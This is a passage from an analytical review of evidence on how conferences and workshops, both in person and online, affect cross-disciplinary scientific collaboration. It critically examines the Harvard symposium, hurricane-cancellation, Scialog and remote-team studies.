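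One example is William Earnshaw, a cell biologist who in 2013 happened to hear a systems biologist and a computational biologist give a conference talk about the chromosomes of dividing cells. Earnshaw realised that his laboratory's experiments could improve their computer models and approached them afterwards. The three laboratories, which used different methods but wanted to solve the same problem, published a joint paper in *Science* in 2018. If this case is typical, organisers should look for people with a shared problem and worry less about differences in method.

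### Shared problems and shared methods at Harvard

The Harvard experiment, which assigned researchers to rooms at random, is a rough test of this idea. Boudreau and colleagues recorded each participant's clinical area, such as neurology or oncology, based on the medical problem they wanted to solve. Participants also said whether they were mainly imagers or clinicians, which is closer to a difference in method. The table shows how many pairs of each type applied for a grant together, calculated from the percentages Boudreau and colleagues report.

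| Type of pair | Same room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 (0.38%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 (0.14%) |
| One imager, one clinician | 9 of about 3,300 (0.27%) | 16 of about 9,760 (0.16%) |
| Two imagers | 6 of about 1,170 (0.51%) | 13 of about 3,510 (0.37%) |
| Two clinicians | 4 of about 2,230 (0.18%) | 4 of about 6,690 (0.06%) |

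Sharing a room did not change how often pairs from different clinical areas applied together. Among pairs from the same area who shared a room, 11 applied together, compared with about three expected at the rate for pairs in different rooms. Those eight extra pairs account for the experiment's whole effect. Differences in method mattered much less. Sharing a room raised the rate of applying together by about 0.11 percentage points for pairs of an imager and a clinician, compared with 0.14 for two imagers and 0.12 for two clinicians.

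Meeting may help people in the same clinical area more because, as Boudreau and colleagues suggest, even two neurologists at the same university often don't know what the other is currently working on or would like to try. Common ground may also make it easier to turn a conversation into a project. And a doctor who has trained for years in one area has little reason to move to another, even after an interesting conversation at a poster.

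The table therefore fits the idea that a shared problem matters more than a shared method, but it rests on very few cases. If two of the 11 same-area pairs had not applied, the difference between same-area and different-area pairs would no longer be significant at the 5% level in a simple test of proportions.

Boudreau and colleagues also tested whether the effect of sharing a room varied with ten characteristics of a pair, and only clinical area gave a significant result. Ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one such result even if there were no real differences. *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, an early draft of the Harvard paper, also reported larger effects for previous co-authors and for pairs that included a woman. The final paper treats neither difference as established.

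The finding about methods is even less certain. Sharing a room had almost the same estimated effect on mixed pairs as on pairs of clinicians, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.27 to 0.27 percentage points. The average effect was only 0.12 points, so sharing a room could have had no effect on mixed pairs, or a much larger effect than on other pairs.

Most importantly, Boudreau and colleagues do not report how many of the 11 same-area pairs joined an imager with a clinician, and the idea is about pairs who share a problem but differ in method. The totals imply only that the number was between one and nine. Nine such pairs would support the idea well, but only one would mean that the meeting mostly brought together people who shared both a problem and a method.

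Clinical area is also an imperfect measure of whether two people share a problem. Two oncologists usually share years of training as well, while an imaging physicist who wants to study brain tumours may share only the problem with an oncologist. Lane and colleagues also use clinical area to measure similarity in training. A quarter of participants worked in neurology and another quarter in oncology, so most same-area pairs must have come from one of those two areas.

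### Political scientists by theme

The hurricane study covers far more people, though nearly all of them were political scientists. Campos and colleagues compared how participants collaborated when their papers were in the same theme of the conference programme and when they were in different themes. They did this for everyone in the programme, and again for sole authors, chairs and discussants, who were almost certain to attend. The intervals in the table come from their standard errors.

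| Participants and partners | Usual rate | Change after cancellation, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, same theme | 4.9% | −2.5 (−3.8 to −1.1) |
| Everyone, different themes | 12.8% | −1.2 (−2.9 to 0.5) |
| Almost certain to attend, same theme | 4.8% | −1.2 (−2.8 to 0.4) |
| Almost certain to attend, different themes | 11.1% | −1.9 (−4.0 to 0.2) |

In the full sample, the cancellation halved the share of people who found a partner in their own theme and had no clear effect on partnerships across themes. Campos and colleagues conclude that conferences mainly help people who already work on closely related topics. But among those almost certain to attend, the fall within themes was half as large and no longer statistically significant, while the fall across themes was larger and significant at the 10% level.

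The second group should give the clearer answer, but it leaves out people listed only as co-authors, who are probably more inclined to work in teams. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide part of the effect.

Even so, the people left out are unlikely to explain the difference between the two estimates. They make up 31% of the full sample, so their rate of same-theme partnerships would have to fall by roughly five percentage points to account for it. Their usual rate is only about 5%, which means the cancellation would have had to eliminate nearly all these partnerships. Chance has probably distorted at least one of the estimates.

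All four intervals also include a fall of two percentage points, so the data can't show whether the conference mattered more within themes or across them.

The themes can show at most whether a conference connects specialties within political science, because different themes are not different disciplines. Someone who studies elections and someone who studies courts may have taken the same methods courses and publish in the same journals.

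Campos and colleagues found that conferences reduce clustering among co-authors, meaning a researcher's co-authors are less likely to have worked with one another. This suggests that conferences help people find partners outside their usual circle, even if those partners have similar training.

### Six years of papers and citations

Lane and colleagues followed participants in the Harvard symposium for much longer than in the original experiment. Their data cover the 306 participants whose badges worked. These participants formed 15,817 pairs who came on the same night, and 4,206 of those pairs shared a room. The researchers counted joint papers and citations from 2013 to 2018, leaving out 2012 because many papers from that year would have been under way before the symposium.

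In a 2019 draft, Lane and colleagues distinguish between sharing a field and sharing an interest. They explain that a neurologist and a psychologist can both study sleep disorders, while two neurologists may have no research topic in common. They measured overlap in field using the clinical areas from the original experiment, and overlap in interests by counting the subject keywords that both people's papers had carried before 2012. The US National Library of Medicine assigns these keywords, so researchers can't choose them to make their work look closer to someone else's.

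The study used the random room assignments to estimate the effect of a conversation, because people choose whom to talk to and simply comparing pairs who talked with pairs who didn't would be misleading. In effect, it divided the difference in later papers between same-room and different-room pairs by the difference in how many pairs talked. This assumes that sharing a room affected later work only through conversations that the badges detected. If the badges missed many conversations, the method exaggerates the effect of each one.

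The clearest support for the overlap hypothesis comes from evidence on learning. Lane and colleagues looked for keywords that one person had used before the symposium and the other used only afterwards. For pairs who already shared three to 11 keywords, a conversation raised the share of later keywords acquired from the other person from 4.1% to 7.7%. That is about six keywords per scientist, roughly as many as one paper has. Conversations had no clear effect on pairs who shared fewer or more keywords.

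Overlap in clinical area was the important measure for joint papers and citations. The table shows the estimated effect of a conversation on each pair over six years. Two people overlapped partially if, for example, one worked on neurology and the other on a problem that spanned neurology and endocrinology.

| Overlap in clinical area | Share of pairs | Joint papers | Citations of each other's other work |
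|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | +0.06 | −0.3 |
| Partial | 1.9% | +1.2 | +3.5 |
| Complete | 12.6% | −1.0 | −3.1 |

The increase of 1.2 papers for pairs with partial overlap is the figure most relevant to organisers. It was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.2 papers to a gain of 2.6, though it seems large for a 90-minute session. The difference between pairs with partial and complete overlap was statistically significant.

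Only about 300 pairs had partial overlap, and about 80 of them shared a room. These 80 pairs published, on average, about 0.2 more papers together than the comparison with other rooms would predict. That comes to about 16 extra papers in total, which one productive pair could have written. The average and standard deviation that Lane and colleagues report imply that at least one pair in their data wrote 32 or more papers together.

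A few such pairs could also explain why pairs from the same clinical area who talked seemed to lose one paper each. Lane and colleagues give an interval of −1.7 to −0.2, but the standard error in their results implies a wider one, about −2.2 to 0.2. In the 2019 draft, they reported that similarity had no direct effect on joint papers, so the published finding is suggestive at best.

This is also hard to reconcile with the grant applications. At the same symposium, using the same measure of clinical area, sharing a room made same-area pairs more likely to apply for grants together but apparently not to publish together. Lane and colleagues suggest that people facing a deadline choose partners who are easy to work with, and care more about complementary skills when they have more time. That may be true, but there were so few collaborations that both results could be partly due to chance.

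The finding on citations is firmer because it appears in the simple comparison between rooms. Sharing a room reduced citations between two people from the same clinical area by about 0.4 (95% interval 0.1 to 0.7). Lane and colleagues think that researchers who discover how similar their work is may start to see each other as rivals. The researchers may instead have made their projects more different to avoid duplicating work, which could be a useful result of a meeting.

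The estimated loss of 3.1 citations per conversation is less reliable. It implies that same-area pairs who talked went on to cite each other −2.2 times on average, which is impossible, so the model fits these pairs badly. The abstract's description of citing each other "between three and seven times less" is based on differences in the number of citations, not ratios.

Some evidence suggests that ideas crossed between fields. When people whose clinical areas overlapped only partly or not at all cited each other, 42.6% of the cited papers had one of the symposium's imaging technologies in the title if the pair had shared a room, compared with 31.3% if they had not. Someone who shared a room with an imaging specialist may have learned what the technology could do without wanting to write a paper with them.

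### What researchers lose when a distant partner dies

Even if meetings can bring distant researchers together, those partnerships may not be especially productive. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, studied this using the unexpected deaths of 63 eminent life scientists who were still active when they died between 1995 and 2008. They followed the publications of 9,006 of these scientists' co-authors, some of whom had worked with more than one of them.

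They measured how far apart two researchers' expertise was from the journals they published in:

distance between i and j = Σₐ Σ_b (share of i's papers in journal a) × (share of j's papers in journal b) × d(a, b)

Here d(a, b) is the distance between two journals. It is 0 if they cite other journals in the same proportions and 1 if they cite no journals in common. If the distance between journals A and B is 0.8, the distance between a biologist who publishes only in A and one who publishes half her papers in A and half in B is 0.4. Si and Wang left out joint papers, which would have made partners look more alike than they were before they worked together.

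The study divided the co-authors into the closest 40%, the most distant 15% and a middle group. After the death, close co-authors published 11.1% fewer papers a year than expected from the middle group's output, and distant co-authors published 13.5% fewer. The middle group's output did not clearly change. The number of highly cited papers, those in the top 15% of their field, fell significantly only for close co-authors, by 10.6%.

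The middle group lost least, which at first seems to contradict the overlap hypothesis. If people with some but not too much in common make the best partners, losing one should hurt most. Si and Wang suggest that moderately distant partners learn from each other and bring different skills, without depending on each other too heavily.

A simpler explanation, though, is that distant partners may be harder to replace because the survivor knows few other people in their field. The fall in output depends on how easily the survivor can replace a partner as well as on how much that partner contributed, and a moderately distant partner might be very valuable but easy to replace. The results for partners at the same institution fit this explanation, since a campus may have only one or two people with the right unusual expertise. Among these partners, distant co-authors' output fell by about 28% to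 37% relative to the middle group, depending on the measure, and three of the four estimates were statistically significant.

The evidence that close and distant co-authors both lose more than those in the middle is inconclusive. Si and Wang chose their three groups after seeing the pattern in the data, although they report similar results with other cut-offs. A formal test for the U-shape was not significant (p = 0.16). When Si and Wang examined distant co-authors separately, they found no clear change in output ten years later.

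The study is also little help in deciding which strangers an organiser should introduce. All the pairs had already found each other and published together, so the distant partners had overcome any difficulty in communicating. Many other distant partnerships may have failed before producing a paper. The data also cover only the life sciences, so even the distant partners may have had more in common than a biologist and an economist.

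### Whether longer contact changes the answer

Evidence from other settings is mixed. People at computer science conferences mostly picked up ideas close to their own work. But when laboratories moved into the same building in Paris, the increase in joint papers seemed to come mainly from laboratories that had worked on different topics. In the American startup workspace, companies that differed most also learned the most from close neighbours.

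These results would be consistent if people from distant fields need more time together than a talk or an evening allows, as advocates of repeated contact argue. A single meeting would then mostly connect similar people, while a shared building or a working group could connect different ones.

However, the difference between similar and dissimilar laboratories in Paris could easily be due to chance, and the startups adopted each other's software tools rather than doing joint research. Scialog's mixed small groups also led strangers to write proposals together within days. But they had all come to work on the same broad topic, so Scialog can't show whether people with less in common would have teamed up as readily.

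### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would assign people to partners by how much they have in common, then count their joint papers several years later. The organiser would measure overlap in problem and in method separately. Each participant would then meet some people who share only their problem, some who share only their method, some who share both and some who share neither, all chosen at random within each category.

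For each type of pair, the researchers would then compare pairs that the draw brought together with pairs that it kept apart. Every participant would meet all four types of partner, so the most sociable people could not all end up in one category and distort the comparison.

*A network approach to mixing delegates at meetings* describes a meeting where each scientist had five 15-minute conversations with people who knew different methods and had different circles of collaborators. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, and measured how far each proposal was from the evaluator's own expertise. An organiser could combine the two methods without much difficulty by assigning conversations instead of reviews.

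The main difficulty is the number of people needed. Suppose that meeting in a small group raises the chance of a joint paper from 0.5% to 2% for pairs who share only a problem, and from 0.1% to 0.6% for pairs who share nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the first increase is larger, about 2,500 pairs of each type would need to meet. A meeting of 60 people with six rounds of four-person groups creates at most 540 pairs in total, so organisers would need at least ten meetings even if they tested only these two types.

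No single workshop could provide that many pairs, but a funder that already runs several a year could within a few years. It would need to use the same survey and random procedure each time, and record the pairs who could have met but didn't.

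## Does the meeting have to be in person?

Ten in-person workshops of 60 people require 600 journeys. If researchers found partners just as well by video, a funder could hold many more meetings for the same money, and people who can't travel could take part.

### The case for meeting online

An academic conference costs about $1,500 per attendee on average, according to research on 270 conferences reported in NIH's *The Future of Scientific Conferencing Proceedings* (2024), a record of workshop talks. In the same volume, a review of 80 scientific societies found a median registration fee of $535 in person and $250 online, and people who attend online don't pay for flights or hotels. Travel also adds to carbon emissions. Travelling to one animal behaviour meeting in 2019 produced more than half a tonne of carbon dioxide for each of the 417 attendees, about 17 times the emissions of meeting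 online.

Online events can reach people who would not have attended in person. When NIH moved a regular seminar online, attendance rose from 900 to 25,000. At global health conferences, which rich countries usually host, only 7.8% of about 36,000 attendees came from low-income countries, partly because of visa restrictions. Changing the location can also help. When organisers held such conferences in low-income countries, the share rose to about half.

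For cross-disciplinary work, the most useful newcomers might be people with only a slight interest in the subject. A statistician is unlikely to fly to a conference on microbes but might watch one online for an afternoon. However, a statistician who watches with the camera off won't meet other attendees. These figures also don't measure how many of the extra attendees came from other fields.

### The case for meeting in person

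Many people who attend online miss face-to-face contact. In *Virtual student-led neuroscience conferencing*, a survey of delegates at British student conferences, 86% liked not having to travel, but 61% disliked having no face-to-face contact.

People who meet online miss, among other things, unscheduled conversation. For *Inside regular lab meetings*, Philipps and Paruschke (2023) attended the weekly meetings of a German team of about 25 optical physicists for over a year, 39 times online and six times on campus. When a campus meeting ended, people gathered in small groups to question the speaker further or discuss something else. When an online meeting ended, they mostly left. A few people stayed on after two of the online meetings, but they had planned to do so. Some may also have talked afterwards in private video calls that the observers couldn't join.

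Another argument is that travel makes people more attentive. In a talk at the NIH workshop, Teplitskiy called in-person conferences a "commitment device", because someone who has paid for a flight and hotel will probably sit through the talks, while a paper on the internet is easy to put off. Social Science Space's *Do Conferences Still Matter?* (2023) argues more broadly that scientists need to meet to build the trust their culture depends on. It warns that without that trust, looser networks with less trust, such as social media, could come to dominate science.

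These arguments suggest that online meetings should produce fewer collaborations. The pandemic gave researchers a chance to check.

### Scialog before and during the pandemic

Scialog went online in 2020 but kept its assigned groups and grants. In *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), Zajdela, Abrams and colleagues compared five online Scialogs with four in-person ones. The meetings took place between 2015 and 2021, with 573 participants and more than 12,000 pairs of participants. The researchers knew who had been in which group, who had known each other before and after the meetings, and who had applied for money together.

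Teams formed about equally well online and in person. According to RCSA (2025), the funder that runs Scialog, 80% of participants submitted a proposal at the online meetings and 88% at the in-person ones, a difference of four people at a meeting of 50.

Assigned sessions had significantly more influence on who teamed up online than in person, where informal contact played a larger role. Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money?* (2022) reports an earlier analysis in which online teammates had spent twice as long together in assigned sessions as other pairs, compared with 1.6 times as long in person. Zajdela attributes the difference to the lack of shared meals and breaks online, which meant participants had to find their teammates in the assigned sessions.

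This doesn't mean that assigned sessions work better online. Suppose ten teams form at each kind of meeting. In person, six begin in assigned groups and four at dinner, while online all ten begin in assigned groups. The assigned groups would seem to matter more online, even though both meetings produce ten teams.

The clearest advantage of meeting in person was that participants got to know more of the other people there. RCSA estimates that the online meetings were about half as effective at this. The organisers had tried to replace the dinners with a "happy hour" on Gather, a platform for informal online socialising, but people were tired after a day of video calls and had other things to do. Knowing more people could lead to joint work years later, when someone needs a skill they remember a colleague having. Proposals written at the meeting or the week after come too early to show whether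 this happens.

An important weakness of the comparison is that the in-person and online meetings differed in more than format. Scialog didn't return to in-person meetings until 2022, so all four in-person meetings took place before the pandemic and all five online ones during it. The online meetings also lasted two days instead of three, and participants had an extra week to write their proposals. The shorter programme and the general exhaustion of 2020 and 2021 could have made online meetings look worse than they are, while the extra week could have made them look better. Comparing the real schedules with alternative ones gives good evidence about assigned sessions within each format, but doesn't remove these differences between the formats.

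The grants may also have hidden some of the disadvantage of meeting online. An online event with no grant to win might do much worse than the same event in person.

### The large physics meetings

The same study also examined three March Meetings of the American Physical Society, which attract about 10,000 people. It covered the publication records of more than 250,000 pairs of people who spoke in sessions there. Again, the online and in-person meetings had similar results. Both were much less effective than the small Scialogs at starting new collaborations.

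Despite this result, large conferences may still lead to collaboration mainly through chance conversations, which moving online should reduce most. A meeting of 10,000 people has about 50 million pairs, so the data cover only a small fraction of them, presumably people who spoke in the same session. If most partnerships at large conferences begin in the corridors, between people who weren't on the same panel, moving online could prevent many of them with little effect on these figures.

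Zajdela also suggests that people at online meetings may be less inclined to team up with others like themselves. That would be an advantage for cross-disciplinary meetings, since people who meet in person can easily find someone from their own field at lunch. So far this is only a possibility, and RCSA has gone back to meeting in person.

### Coming up with ideas by video

Once two people have met, they still need an idea to work on. In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (*Nature*, 2022), Brucks and Levav tested whether video makes it harder to come up with one. In the laboratory, they asked 301 pairs, half in the same room and half on video, to think of new uses for a flying disc or bubble wrap. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Levav works, reports that pairs in the same room produced 15% to 20% more ideas. According to the NIH volume, online pairs had only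 half as many ideas, which does not match other accounts.

The researchers then repeated the test with 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company in Finland, Hungary, India, Israel and Portugal. They paired the engineers at random and gave each pair about an hour, in person or by video, to think of new products and choose one idea to submit. The in-person pairs again had more ideas, and raters found those ideas more original.

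Brucks and Levav found no evidence that pairs who met by video were worse at choosing an idea, and some preliminary evidence that they were better. The in-person pairs had more ideas, and Brucks told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that their best idea was also better than the online pairs' best. But according to Scientific American, the ideas that pairs finally submitted were equally good in both groups. The in-person pairs may have overlooked their best ideas, or the online pairs may have judged theirs more carefully.

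Brucks and Levav think video narrows people's attention. Eye-tracking showed that online partners looked mostly at each other and the task, while partners in the same room looked around it and noticed more of the objects there. People who noticed more objects also tended to have more ideas. If this explanation is right, turning off the camera while thinking of ideas should help, and Brucks advises people to do this so that they can walk about.

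Writing might help too. In another experiment presented at the NIH workshop, groups who wrote their ideas online produced more ideas, and more original ones, than groups who talked by video, though the video groups' ideas were more feasible. The experiment had no in-person group, so it can't show whether writing online fully makes up for not meeting in person.

This is stronger evidence about the format than the Scialog comparison because the researchers assigned people to video at random, but it concerns a much narrower question. The engineers already had partners, worked for the same company and didn't have to continue the project after an hour. Two researchers from different fields may need weeks to find an idea that suits them both, and could think of part of it outside a meeting.

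The field experiment also excluded results from engineers in Poland, who took part in a hotel conference room, because so many ignored the instructions. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes the study on their "notable preoccupation with the hotel catering's coffee and cookie station". Excluding them was reasonable, but many conferences take place in similar settings.

### What remote teams produce

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, looked instead at finished research, analysing 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications. They counted a team as remote if its members worked in two or more cities, and asked whether its work was disruptive, meaning that it replaced earlier work instead of building on it.

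Their measure, D, uses the papers that came later:

D = (share that cite the paper but not its references) − (share that cite both)

If 50% of the later papers cite only the paper, 30% cite both it and its references, and 20% cite only the references, D is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome, which built on much existing work, scores −0.017. Lin and colleagues counted any paper with a score above zero as disruptive.

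By this measure, 28% of papers from teams in one city were disruptive, compared with 22% when the authors were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the share fell from 67% to 55%.

However, remote teams differ from local ones in more than distance. They tend to be larger and more recent, they are more common in some fields, and their members may know each other less well. When Lin and colleagues adjusted for such differences and compared the same authors' local and remote work, the gap shrank from six percentage points to less than one for papers (20.4% against 19.5%) and to 1.7 points for patents. So most of the original gap has little to do with distance itself.

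Even the small gap that remains may come from the type of project rather than from distance, because the same scientist will choose different partners for different projects. She might work on a hunch with a colleague next door, but write to a laboratory abroad when she needs its telescope data. The second paper would be less disruptive even if distance had no effect.

The division of labour fits this explanation. Lin and colleagues examined statements of who did what in 89,575 papers from four journals. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time in local teams and 51% of the time in remote teams, but were about equally likely to perform experiments in either. Distance may have made it harder to think together, as Lin and colleagues believe, or the teams may have had the idea first and then recruited distant members for particular tasks.

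The inequality within remote teams is harder to dismiss. In local teams, two authors were about as likely to conceive the research together whether their citation records were similar or very different. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for authors with similar records and 23% for those with the most unequal records. A junior researcher who joins a remote team may become a co-author without having much say in the research question.

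Remote work isn't worse by every measure, either. Papers from more distant teams received more citations on average in their first five years.

### More distant partnerships after 2020

If video has made distance matter less, publication records should show more collaboration between distant researchers since the pandemic. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) examined 1.6 million preprints from 2000 to 2023, mostly in physics, computer science and mathematics. The share of co-author pairs at different institutions had been falling since 2015 but rose from 2021. The average distance between co-authors, which had been growing for years, began to grow much faster.

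Venturini and colleagues describe this as an increase in cross-border partnerships, although they measured distance and institutions rather than borders. By their measure, a partnership between Paris and Marseille is far more remote than one between Strasbourg and Freiburg, just across the German border.

They also found that first-year citations of preprints on subjects other than COVID-19 fell after 2020, following two decades of growth. They suggest that research suffered because people had fewer spontaneous conversations in person.

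A before-and-after comparison like this can show roughly when distant partnerships grew but not why, because the pandemic affected every country and field at once and left no unaffected group for a difference-in-differences estimate. Video calls may explain the growth, but borders also began to reopen from 2021, so some of the new partners may have met at the first conferences after lockdown. A change in the mix of subjects could also have increased distant partnerships, if fast-growing fields are more international.

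The link between distance and citations is weaker still. Citations could have fallen because more papers were competing for attention, or because researchers lost months of laboratory time. If remote work was responsible, the fall should have been steepest for teams that became more spread out, but Venturini and colleagues did not analyze those teams separately. Their results are good evidence that distant collaboration grew after 2020, but provide little evidence about whether it was worse.

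### A conference at six linked sites

Organisers who want both wide access and coffee breaks can stream an in-person conference to people at home. This hybrid format is the most expensive, according to the NIH volume, because it needs both a venue and technical staff. RCSA decided against it for Scialog because it is hard to keep in-person and remote participants on an equal footing.

Organizers can also hold the conference at several local sites linked by video. A music psychology conference did this in 2018, with sites in Europe, the Americas and Australia. A speaker at the NIH workshop said the format raised attendance by 50% and cut emissions per person by 70%.

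In *MEEhubs2024*, Wenger, Bakkeren and colleagues (2025) give the best description of how such an event works. In January 2024, they ran a free three-day conference on microbial ecology and evolution at six universities in Europe and North America, across five time zones. Other people joined from home or gathered at "watch parties". They divided the talks evenly among the six sites and the online speakers, so that every site had some live talks and its audience didn't have to watch a screen all day.

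Of 150 participants who answered a question about future meetings, 111 preferred linked sites, 22 preferred a single site with an online option, and only eight wanted everyone in one place. But fewer than one in five registrants answered either survey, and people who dislike linked sites presumably didn't sign up.

Some participants complained that they already knew many of the people at their local site, so they met few new colleagues. Attendance at some talks and posters was low because free registration had encouraged people to sign up and then stay at home. Sessions at other sites took place at inconvenient hours, and participants had no time to watch the recordings afterwards. Online participants made significantly fewer new professional contacts than those at the sites, and some felt like second-class attendees.

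Conversations between sites were especially hard to arrange. Someone at a site who wants to talk privately to someone at home needs a quiet room and a computer, and few universities have dozens of spare rooms. The organisers offered short online networking sessions, but hardly anyone used them, even though participants had said they wanted more contact of this kind.

The complaint about familiar faces reflects a basic limitation of linked sites. People meet their neighbours in person and everyone else by video, yet the hurricane study suggests that neighbours least need a conference to find each other. Local sites would be more useful for cross-disciplinary work if organisers invited several departments to each one, so that people could meet strangers from other fields in their own city. Nearly all the microbiologists came from the natural sciences, so their conference couldn't test this.

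### Starting a project and carrying it on

Members of a remote team may have first met in person. Zajdela and Landry cite a 2015 survey in which one in six collaborators who worked in different places had first met at a conference. Some of the remote teams in the study by Lin and colleagues probably also began with a meeting in person.

Teams seem to be able to continue an existing project by video reasonably well. During the lockdowns, the optical physicists used their online meetings to criticise results, change experiments and suggest new directions, but they already knew each other and could mostly follow one another's work. Research on virtual teams in general, summarised in the NIH volume, found that teams performed worse as tasks became more complex, but better if they had met face to face at least once. Meeting may have helped, or well-run teams may be more likely to make the effort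 to meet. In Paris, laboratories that stopped sharing a building did not clearly stop working together, though the estimate was imprecise.

Video probably hinders the start of a project less when the organiser knows who should meet whom and introduces them than when the organiser relies on coffee breaks. Scialog's organisers put strangers into small groups, and this worked online, but video was poor at producing introductions that nobody had planned.

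A plausible compromise would be to spend the travel budget on a first meeting and do the rest by video. This would suit partners from different fields, who have the most to explain to each other at the beginning. However, the evidence for it comes from separate studies of different stages of collaboration, and none followed the same partnerships from a first meeting to a joint paper in both formats.

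### A fair test

To settle the matter, an organiser would have to randomly assign applicants for one workshop to an online or in-person version, after they had all agreed to accept either. Both versions would have the same length, speakers, method of assigning groups, deadline and grants. Researchers would then count how many other participants each person got to know, how many joint proposals followed and, a few years later, how many joint papers.

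A trial comparing in-person and online meetings would need more than one workshop in each format, because a single very good facilitator or broken microphone could determine the result. If the true shares of people who submit a proposal were 88% in person and 80% online, as at Scialog, the trial would need about 325 people in each format for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is six or seven workshops of 50 people per format, and more in practice, because teammates submit together and so their results aren't independent. Detecting a difference in joint papers would take far more workshops.

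A trial that randomly assigns people to meet online or in person would leave out those with most to gain from online meetings, because only people who can travel could agree to take part. To measure the benefit of wider access, the organiser could choose at random which workshops to hold online and which in person, announce the formats before applications open, and compare who applies. Online workshops that produce slightly fewer partnerships per participant could still produce more in total if enough people attend who otherwise wouldn't.

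## Do meetings add research, and do the partnerships last?

A workshop can produce many partnerships without adding any research, because new collaborations may simply replace existing ones (displacement). Suppose a biologist has time for four papers a year. After meeting a statistician at a workshop, she writes one of the four with him instead of with a colleague in her department. The organiser can count a new collaboration, but the biologist still writes four papers and her colleague has lost a co-author.

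Sceptics have good reason to suspect that partnerships formed at meetings often displace other research. Researchers have limited time, so a new partnership adds to research only if it makes them more productive, brings in new money or takes time from something other than research. Most studies of meetings would miss displacement because they count only the papers or proposals that participants write with one another, not the work they stop doing with outsiders.

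### What replaced the missing partnerships

After the hurricane cancelled the 2012 political science meeting, participants wrote less with one another. If collaborations from the meeting only replaced other work, participants would have made up the difference by writing more with other people or alone. To check, Campos and colleagues counted each participant's journal articles in the third and fourth calendar years after the meeting. The table leaves out people listed at both conferences in the same year, because their totals are identical in the two groups. The intervals come from the study's standard errors.

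| Change per 100 participants after the cancellation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with another participant | −3.9 | −8.8 to 1.0 |
| Joint papers with outsiders only | +2.4 | −1.8 to 6.5 |
| Single-authored papers | −1.4 | −6.1 to 3.4 |
| All papers | −2.9 | −10.5 to 4.8 |
| New co-authors from the meeting | −5.6 | −9.5 to −1.7 |
| All new co-authors | +0.8 | −8.0 to 9.6 |

Only the fall in new co-authors from the meeting is statistically significant. The other estimates suggest that papers with outsiders replaced about 60% of the lost papers with participants. People also seem to have found about as many new co-authors as usual, but outside the conference.

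However, the estimates are too imprecise to show how much displacement there was. Total output would have fallen by 3.9 papers per 100 people with no displacement and not at all with complete displacement, and both figures are well inside the interval for all papers. The study would have needed about eight times as much data to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart.

The totals also cover only a fixed list of journals, so they miss books, which many political scientists write. They don't show how the cancellation affected outsiders either. An outsider who wrote with a participant because the meeting was cancelled might otherwise have written a paper with somebody else.

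### Better partners for the same number of papers

Supporters of conferences can reply that the quality of papers matters more than their number. When two participants published together, their paper appeared in a journal ranked on average 5.0 places lower out of 149 if the hurricane had cancelled their meeting (95% interval 0.5 to 9.5). The paper was also nine percentage points less likely to appear in the top quarter of journals by impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite a journal.

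This comparison includes only pairs who published, so the average could have fallen because the cancellation led to more weak papers or because it prevented good ones. The second explanation fits better, because the estimates for all possible pairs imply that about 58 fewer published in top-quarter journals, which accounts for the whole fall in the number of pairs who published together.

Campos and colleagues think conferences improve these papers by helping people find better partners, rather than by letting existing partners discuss their work face to face. To test this, they checked whether the cancellation did more harm to co-authored papers on the programme when at least two co-authors had been due to attend. They found no difference, but the test was weak because only 206 of these papers had been published in a journal.

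It is also unclear whether new or existing partners benefit more, because the answer depends on how pairs are classified. After the cancellation, new partners' papers appeared 6.0 places lower, compared with 0.6 for people who had published together before. But some of the "new" partners published together soon after the meeting and had probably started work before it. When the researchers counted these pairs as existing partners, the fall was 8.3 places for existing partners and 3.5 for new ones. Conferences may therefore help people revive partnerships that are hard to keep up at a distance, as well as start new ones.

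The fall in clustering among co-authors, a sign that people found partners outside their usual circle, gives some support to the idea of better matching. The study measured clustering with this coefficient:

clustering = (pairs of co-authors who have written together) / (all pairs of co-authors)

Someone with four co-authors has six such pairs. If three of them have written together, the coefficient is 0.5.

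Clustering fell by 0.047, 0.040 and 0.039 after the three earlier meetings in the series, but by only 0.030 after the cancelled one. With controls, and excluding people listed at both conferences, the cancellation left clustering 0.021 higher than it would have been (p = 0.04), which is nearly a tenth of its usual level. With those people included, the estimate was about a quarter as large and not statistically significant.

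This is suggestive, but the fall in clustering also varies a lot between years without a hurricane. At the Midwest conference, which served as the comparison, it almost doubled from 0.022 after the 2010 meeting to 0.043 after the 2011 meeting. One cancelled meeting isn't enough to tell whether the smaller change in 2012 was unusual.

Better matching could be valuable even if nobody writes more papers. Suppose an economist writes two papers a year on hospital waiting times. If she writes one of them with a nurse who knows that staff often record arrivals late, she still writes two, but one no longer relies on faulty data. Funders of cross-disciplinary meetings may want this kind of displacement, because they aim to change what researchers work on.

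They would still need to show that the new work is better than the work it replaced. The hurricane study can't show that, because its journal comparison leaves out papers that participants wrote with outsiders. Journal rank is also a poor measure of the benefit to a whole field. Leading journals have room for a limited number of papers, so when one pair moves up five places, another probably moves down.

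### Scores for the Harvard applications

At Harvard, reviewers' scores for same-room pairs did not clearly differ from those for other pairs. This is weak evidence that the partnerships were equally good, because the same-room pairs submitted only 18 applications. Even a comparison with all the other applications would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

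The experiment also can't show whether the symposium increased the total number of applications. Everyone who attended shared a room with other people, and nobody who missed the evening could lead an application, so there was no comparison group. Someone who applied with a person from their room might otherwise have applied with a colleague from their own hospital.

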